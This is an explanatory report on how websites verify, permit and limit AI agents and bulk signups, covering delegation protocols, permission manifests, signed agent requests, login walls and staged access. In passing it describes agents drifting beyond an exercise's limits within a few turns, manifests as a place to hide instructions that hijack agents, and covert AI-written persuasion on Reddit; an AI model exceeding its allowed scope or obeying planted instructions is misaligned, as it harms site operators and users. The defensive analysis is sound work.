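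Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, and Meta took a different approach in October with the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. The user signs in on a business's own page and chooses what the agent may do there. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, but require the user to sign in before the agent can see reservations and to approve any booking. A user who shares a password instead gives the agent access to the whole account. Poppy also covers both permissions at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, the business's and the user's, since the business publishes what it allows and the user decides how much of that to grant.

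The October draft of the Personal Agent Protocol let the user choose only between read-only and write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) on poppy.md, an independent site that tracks the protocol. Someone who wants an agent to change a delivery date might have to let it cancel the order as well. An extension described in Charles's *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (2026) reduces this problem by having the company propose a specific action, which the user must approve in exactly that form. Signed approvals were still only planned in November, so a company may have only its own records to rely on if a customer disputes an order.

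### Telling agents what a site allows

A permission manifest is a file in which a site's operator lists what agents may do. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a format modelled on robots.txt. Robots.txt mainly covers which pages a visitor may fetch, and the new file also covers what an agent may click and submit. A forum might let agents post ten times an hour, or require a person's confirmation before they follow links. Under one sample rule, an agent that creates an account adds "_bot" to the end of its username. The team also built a tool that turns a plain instruction, such as a ban on agents registering, into rules for the site's buttons and forms.

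An agent's software can enforce some of these rules without relying on the model, by checking the file before each click and blocking anything the site forbids. Broader rules, such as a ban on unsolicited messages, go into the model's instructions, and the model may not follow them. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident, a reminder to stay within the exercise lost much of its effect within a few turns. A ban on registering would therefore be more reliable if the software blocked the signup button than if the ban were only in the model's instructions.

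Marro and colleagues left enforcement out of the format so that small sites could use it without extra infrastructure. A hostile agent can therefore ignore the file. They point out that major search engines have mostly followed robots.txt, while many scrapers have ignored it because their goals conflict with the site's. They expect agent developers to comply to avoid being blocked, and they expect shops and booking services to benefit from agents' visits. Sites that depend on advertising have less reason to adopt the format.

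The manifest also gives a malicious site another place to hide instructions that hijack an agent. Marro and colleagues recommend treating the manifest like any other untrusted text.

Several rival formats already exist. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) traces 56 requests to an unfamiliar scanner that was looking for a file called an Agent-Ready Web Profile. Based on the scanner's name, an automated report on the blog's server logs had said it was probably looking for WordPress. WorkOS and Poppy also have their own files. An operator could publish clear rules in one format and still get visits from agents that read only another.

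### Signup channels built for agents

A few companies now let agents open accounts without using the signup form. In April, Cloudflare (2026) introduced a system it designed with the payments company Stripe. A user who has logged in to Stripe can ask an agent to put a website online. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user's email address doesn't already have one. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can do everything else. The agent never receives the user's card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one company.

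This arrangement gives Cloudflare an identified customer who has accepted its terms and can pay the bill. That achieves much of what a login requirement is for, and no one has to pretend that a human filled in the form.

In June 2026, Cloudflare went further by letting an agent put code online before anyone signs up (*Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*). Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless someone claims it through a link the agent gives its user. Whoever opens the link first becomes the owner, so an agent that posts it in public could give the account to a stranger.

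According to *Temporary Cloudflare accounts*, Cloudflare limits how quickly visitors can create these accounts and makes their computers solve a puzzle first. Douceur showed that such puzzles don't limit the total number of accounts. But unclaimed accounts expire after an hour, so someone who can open one a minute will never hold more than about 60 unclaimed accounts at once. An hour is still long enough to do damage, since 15 systems ran the malicious PyPI package in about that time. The limits on what a temporary account can do therefore also matter.

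WorkOS's protocol similarly lets a site give an agent a few permissions immediately and more after a person claims the account. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, already publishes this kind of file for agents, but it requires the user to sign in and authorise access.

Companies that sell to software developers have an obvious reason to open such channels. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an agent stuck at a signup form may take its work elsewhere, and for Cloudflare that could mean losing a paying customer. A discussion forum has less to gain from members that are software. Most of these channels also depend on a person who is willing to be named, so they would have been little use to the letter's writer, who wanted to join forums and had orders not to use its operator's identity.

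### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The IETF has not finished standardising Web Bot Auth. Its working group was due to submit the specifications for approval by the end of April, according to *web-bot-auth*. In August, the core document was still a personal proposal by Meunier and Major. The group published its own first version in September, and that draft can still change.

Companies have started using the protocol anyway. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection firm DataDome found Meta signing some of Muse's requests from around 12 October. Amazon had started blocking Muse about three weeks earlier, accusing it of not identifying itself. Meta did not announce the change, and few of the requests carried a signature.

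Signing only a few requests gives sites very little protection from impostors. Suppose a site receives 1,000 real requests from an agent and 1,500 from software using its name. If the real agent signs 5% of its requests, the site can confirm 50 of them. Of the other 2,450, 61% are fake, compared with 60% of all the requests. If the agent signed every request and its operator said so, the site would know that any unsigned request under that name was fake.

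Poppy is reportedly more widespread. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, relays Sierra's statements that every Shopify store automatically publishes a Poppy file and that Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But on 17 November, the files at three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury still used version 0.4, so an agent built only for the new version 1.0 could not have used them. Three stores are a small sample, but Shopify generates the files automatically, so other Shopify stores probably had the same problem.

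In November, Cloudflare announced a coalition that will take proposals on delegation to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the members, so it is hard to judge how much of the industry supports the coalition.

### Abusers who do not sign

One objection to all these systems is that an attacker won't use them. An attacker could instead set up a new domain and sign every request correctly, so a site that automatically trusted valid signatures would be worse off than before.

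The best reply is that signatures help sites find the agents they want to admit, and let sites be stricter with the rest. In the earlier example, a detector blocked 1,900 automated signups and 980 people. If 500 of the automated signups came from harmless assistants that signed their requests, the site could let those in without weakening its detector. It would still block the other 1,400. It would also block the 980 people, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests.

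Sites can't treat every unsigned visitor as hostile. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender, who may be a person. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises public services to demand a signature from agents that declare themselves, but expects other agents to be indistinguishable from ordinary customers. The briefing therefore recommends limiting consequential actions for everyone, for example with spending caps and a way to undo mistakes. These measures would also protect a site if someone hijacked a signed agent.

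### Gatekeepers and small operators

Signatures could also give a few companies control over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* sets conditions for its list of signed agents, including compliance with a company policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply and generate enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes them from the list if their traffic stops. Someone who builds an agent for personal use could sign every request correctly and still never qualify.

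The protocol doesn't require such a list. Any site can check a signature itself, even if it has never dealt with the operator before, and decide how much to trust the operator. But many small sites use a company like Cloudflare to avoid this kind of work, and they will probably accept its default settings. An open protocol could therefore still leave most decisions to a few firms, including Cloudflare, which also helps write the standard.

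Large operators have an advantage even where there is no list, because they can negotiate with individual sites. Neely notes that Yelp, for instance, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. A signature would make it easier for Yelp to recognise a paying agent, but wouldn't help anyone who can't afford the fee.

### What signing reveals about users

Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces anonymity, and they warn against tying a key to an individual. A signature from a popular agent reveals only that one of its many users is visiting. But someone who runs a personal agent from their own domain shows the same address to every site, so the sites could link that person's visits by sharing records. Agents in the user's own browser are a harder problem, because an operator can't safely put its private key on every customer's computer, and a separate key for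 each customer could be used to track them.

Delegation reveals more about the user, since the site may learn their verified email address. Charles describes how Poppy addresses this by giving each company a different identifier for the same person, much as a personhood credential does. Companies could still match email addresses if the user gives them all the same one.

The agent's provider also learns where its users have accounts. WorkOS presents this as a benefit to providers, which would become "the identity broker for every service a user's agent touches". If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may learn little more this way, because it can already see the pages the agent visits. People who sign up by hand usually give the site an email address too. The main loss of privacy therefore comes from using the agent at all, and a person who wants to keep an account secret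 from the provider would have to open it without the agent.

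## What login requirements still protect

Signatures help with agents whose operators want sites to recognise them. Login requirements also have to deal with people who secretly open accounts in bulk, and the harm they do depends on what the site is protecting. Someone copying a site's content with a thousand accounts can take a thousand times as much as one account is allowed to read. A thousand accounts can decide a poll with one vote each. At an AI company, each new account may come with free credit that its owner can resell.

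### Limits on copying

Twitter, now X, stopped showing posts to logged-out visitors at the end of June 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scraping. The next day he capped how many posts each account could read per day, at first 6,000 for verified accounts, 600 for unverified ones and 300 for new unverified ones.

Limiting requests per network address instead of per account has become less useful. In *Hornets Jamming Us Up*, Robinson (2026) described a swarm of scrapers at the American political forum Free Republic in November. They seemed to be using ordinary people's home connections, which Robinson guessed AI trainers were renting. A limit on each address does little against visitors who spread their requests over thousands of homes. Robinson shut out everyone who wasn't logged in, but had reversed the change by early afternoon the same day.

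Reddit, a much larger network of forums, is planning a similar change. On 29 October 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would become "a primarily logged-in experience". *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter were logged out. Huffman wrote that "the vast majority" of unauthorised copying happens through logged-out pages, without giving figures. His claim is plausible, but scrapers don't yet need accounts on Reddit, so it doesn't show how many would open them if they had to.

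*Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the plan will still let logged-out visitors see the homepage and any page they reach from a search engine or a shared link. Reddit will therefore still have to tell readers from scrapers on those pages without relying on accounts.

Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments. If it capped each account at reading 1,000 of them a day, copying everything in a year would take roughly 74,000 accounts, equal to 0.14% of Reddit's daily logged-in users. At $0.10 each, the average price of a British phone verification, the accounts would cost about $7,400. If Reddit banned each account after one day, the scraper would need about 27 million accounts, which would cost $2.7 million.

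Even the higher figure is small compared with the $60 million a year that Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit for its content. The calculation leaves out network addresses and the work of running the accounts, but those would have to be very expensive to make up the difference. The cap helps more by making the copying visible, since 74,000 new scraping accounts a day would be hard to miss. It does almost nothing to stop someone who wants only the latest posts from one forum, because that takes just a few accounts.

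An account also lets the operator trace activity. Reddit began requiring a login for its older interface in July. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit* quotes a user who pointed out that every malicious request would now have an account ID attached. The operator can look up what else that account has done, and has a better contract claim against the account's owner than against a logged-out visitor.

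Smaller publishers have asked readers to register for similar reasons. When the technology news site 404 Media began asking for readers' email addresses, Koebler (2024) cited AI copying as a reason in *We Need Your Email Address*. The art magazine Hyperallergic blamed AI scraping and falling income from advertising and search when it added a sign-in requirement in September 2026 (Schrader, 2026, *Hyperallergic adds paid-only articles and sign-in requirement*).

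Requiring an email address won't keep out a determined scraper, but it lets a publisher reach its readers without going through a search engine or social network. Reddit has a commercial motive too. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Fischer that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones, and Huffman said that Reddit can target advertisements better when users are logged in. A login requirement can benefit a site without stopping any scrapers, so the growing popularity of these requirements is poor evidence that they stop scrapers.

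### Votes and conversations

Digg, where users submit links and vote on them, shut down in March 2026, a few months after its relaunch entered open beta, according to Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that spammers had arrived within hours because Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell concluded that users could no longer trust the votes and comments.

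Mezzell blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" without saying how many of the accounts were agents. Mezzell also blamed people's loyalty to communities they already belonged to, so Digg might have struggled even without bots. But Digg's experience shows a weakness of new sites. An established forum can give less weight to votes from recent accounts, but nearly every account at Digg was recent, so that rule would have reduced the weight of real users' votes too.

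Reddit still has a large bot problem, even though it has many older accounts to compare new ones with. MediaPost reports that it removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day. Spending one minute on each would take 208 moderators working eight hours a day. The figure doesn't measure how many bots Reddit misses or how long the removed accounts had been voting and posting.

Bots that write well may not get reported at all. In the Washington Post, Ho (2025) described an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments from multiple accounts in a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. The experiment had run for months when the researchers told the moderators. They were studying whether AI can change people's opinions, so they needed persuasive comments more than many accounts, and a limit on mass registration would hardly have affected them.

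In March 2026, Huffman announced four measures under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) lists them as a new label for permitted automation, continued removal of spam, checks on selected accounts, and a better way for users to report suspected bots. The label lets developers disclose that an account is automated, which ordinary signup forms do not, though only developers who register their applications can use it.

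Reddit asks for proof that a human is behind an account only when the account shows signs of automation, and it may restrict the account if nobody provides that proof. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks use Apple's Face ID or a passkey on the user's own device, and that Reddit was also considering World ID. A passkey is a login key that a person unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit CEO Steve Huffman as writing that the aim is to confirm that a person is behind an account, "not who that person is".

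These checks show that someone unlocked a device, but not whether that person has other accounts. An honest user whose account looks suspicious loses a few seconds, while someone with a thousand accounts may have to unlock a device repeatedly, which slows large operations somewhat.

Okta goes further, arguing that requiring a passkey at signup would make bulk registration uneconomic. It says it hasn't yet seen passkeys in any signup fraud campaign it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and attackers have little reason to deal with passkeys while so many sites accept a password.

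Volunteer-run forums rely more on people to screen newcomers. According to the letter that Schneier published, many forums on the Lemmy network ask newcomers to write a short application. A volunteer can easily read ten a day. But a language model can write a decent application in seconds, and a person still needs a minute or two to read it. Someone with an agent could therefore overwhelm the volunteers even if none of the applications are approved.

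### Free credit and model access

AI companies sell access through accounts, which they also use to enforce usage limits and refuse customers in some countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of evading those rules to copy its Claude models' abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to Anthropic, the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

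The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each. A busy programmer could reach the same total, so a cap low enough to stop these accounts would probably also stop legitimate customers. Anthropic instead looked for connections between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. In other cases, Anthropic identified the accounts from thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill, although each request looked harmless by itself.

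Anthropic was both the injured party and the investigator, and it used the findings to argue for export controls that would hurt the companies it accused. It says it identified each company with high confidence, partly because other firms had seen the same behaviour, but it published little that an outsider could check. It also didn't say whether people, scripts or agents had opened the accounts.

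Much of the access came through resellers. Anthropic describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place, and the reseller's customers wouldn't necessarily notice. Banning accounts one at a time therefore did little harm to the reseller's business.

Okta looked at how resellers can afford to charge 70–90% less than the official subscription price. One reseller explained on its website that it used accounts with $100 of free cloud credit and charged customers 5–15% of the normal price for using a model, so each account would bring in $5 to $15. If an account brings in $10 and an American phone verification costs $0.26, the reseller would still cover its verification costs if the cloud company closed 97% of the accounts before anyone used the credit. Requiring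 a payment card makes each account more expensive, but that cost could rise a lot before the reseller stopped making a profit.

Okta also found more than 105,000 automated signup attempts at an AI video company that offers free trials. They came from 251 network addresses over about three years, an average of roughly 418 each. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded. Someone could have made these attempts without a browser agent.

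In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. Okta says the checks cover some new accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes them more broadly, as applying to "a few use cases", including routine integrity checks and access to certain capabilities. Someone might therefore use an account for a while before having to prove who they are. Users show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic now also verifies organisations by asking for a legal name, an address and a registration number.

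A reseller with 20,000 accounts would find an identity check much harder to pass than a phone check if it needed a different person for each account. Whether it would depends on whether the checks compare new applicants with earlier ones, which Anthropic doesn't explain. The reseller could also pay people to verify accounts and hand them over. Anthropic has separately tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which it says fraudsters exploited most.

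### What an operator can do after signup

Staged access means giving a new account few powers at first and more as it builds a record. Suppose an AI service offers 100 free requests a day, and someone opens a thousand accounts there. At the end of each day, the operator finds and bans 30% of the fake accounts that are left. In general, N accounts with a daily limit of L can make

N × L / d

requests in total if the operator bans a share d of the remaining accounts each day. Here that comes to about 333,000 requests. Now suppose the operator allows only five requests a day for the first seven days.

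| Rule for new accounts | Requests in the first week | Requests afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day from the start | 305,882 | 27,451 | 333,333 |
| Five a day for seven days, then 100 | 15,294 | 27,451 | 42,745 |
| The same rule, but the accounts stay idle and undetected for a week | 0 | 333,333 | 333,333 |

The week-long delay cuts the total by 87%, because only 82 of the thousand accounts are left when the limit rises. Most of this benefit depends on detection. If the operator catches only 5% of the accounts each day, 698 remain after the week, and the same delay cuts the total by 29%.

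The last row shows how an attacker could get around a rule based on age alone. Okta reports that some attackers leave fake accounts to age so that they look legitimate. If an idle account gives the operator nothing to detect, the attacker only has to wait a week. The operator can instead raise an account's limit only once it has a record of normal use. An agent could imitate normal use, but then the operator would have a week of its behaviour to examine.

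Companies can delay rewards in the same way. According to Okta, Amazon's cloud service was offering new customers $100 of credit in July 2026 and another $100 after they completed certain activities. Holding back half the credit halves what someone can take by opening an account and immediately draining it. It adds little work for real customers, who would probably do some of those activities anyway.

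An operator can limit an attacker even further by using links between accounts. Suppose the thousand accounts share ten payment cards, with a hundred accounts on each. If the operator bans every account on a card as soon as it catches one, the first evening's bans will almost certainly remove all thousand. With the low early limit, the accounts will have made 5,000 requests by then. If the operator had allowed only three accounts per card, the attacker would have needed 334 cards to open the thousand accounts.

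Mistakenly linking accounts does more damage than mistakenly banning one, because it can shut out a whole university department that pays with one card. Operators can reduce that risk by having a person review a group before banning it. Human review is practical when there are few decisions and each one matters. Okta reports that AI startups can get up to $350,000 of credit from Google and up to $100,000 from Anthropic. Startups have to apply for Anthropic's credit, and a reviewer can reasonably spend an hour on an application of that size, but not on every free trial. Review can still fail. One reseller claimed that it used startup credit to keep its prices low.

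The best combination differs between the three uses. For an AI service, a delay is useful because each fake account takes a little more from the service every day until someone finds it. A forum has to protect a single day's vote, so it would do better to count votes only from accounts that existed before the poll opened and to remove linked accounts before announcing the result. A low cap for new accounts helps protect a large archive from scrapers, but it has no effect on pages they have already copied.

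### Costs to honest users

People who only read gain nothing by registering unless they want personalised pages. In Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026), Cornell University researcher Sarah Gilbert says that Reddit's change will leave such readers out of the communities at the heart of the site. Nobody knows yet how many will leave. Reddit has warned that its daily visitors could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026, but Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) attributes the forecast fall to the loss of visitors from search engines. Reddit had not yet begun testing the login requirement when it made the forecast.

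A login also creates a record of what each person reads. Reddit won't ask for real names, and it is relaunching a mode that keeps browsing separate from a user's account, though users can't comment in that mode. Still, when someone logs in under a pseudonym and reads about an illness, Reddit gets a reading history that it didn't have when they visited logged out. If the account's email address contains their name, the pseudonym hides their identity from other users but not from Reddit or anyone who steals its records.

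Identity documents reveal much more. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when Anthropic introduced its checks, some users worried about who would store their data. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the documents, and that the images stay with Persona, which runs the checks, though Anthropic can view them if it needs to. Users therefore have to trust both companies.

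Some honest people can't complete Anthropic's identity check. Anthropic doesn't accept digital or temporary paper IDs, and its instructions used to allow a webcam for the selfie but now mention only a phone. The earlier version also listed living in an unsupported location and being under 18 among the possible reasons for a ban after verification. Someone who sends in a passport to show that they aren't a fraudster may lose the account because of their age or location.

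Staged access burdens newcomers most. In the invented example, an honest new user gets 35 requests in the first week instead of 700. Someone who joins a forum to ask one urgent question may be unable to post it until the answer no longer matters. Operators can reduce this burden by restricting only the features that fake accounts would exploit. For example, a forum could let newcomers ask questions immediately but make them wait to vote or post links, which are more useful to spammers.

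Small sites have fewer of these options. They don't have enough data to recognise linked accounts, and few can pay reviewers. Many will probably hire a large verification company, as even Anthropic did. A small site then depends on that company's prices and error rates, and anyone the company wrongly rejects may be shut out of every site that uses it. Outside help may not be enough, since Digg paid for it and still had to close.
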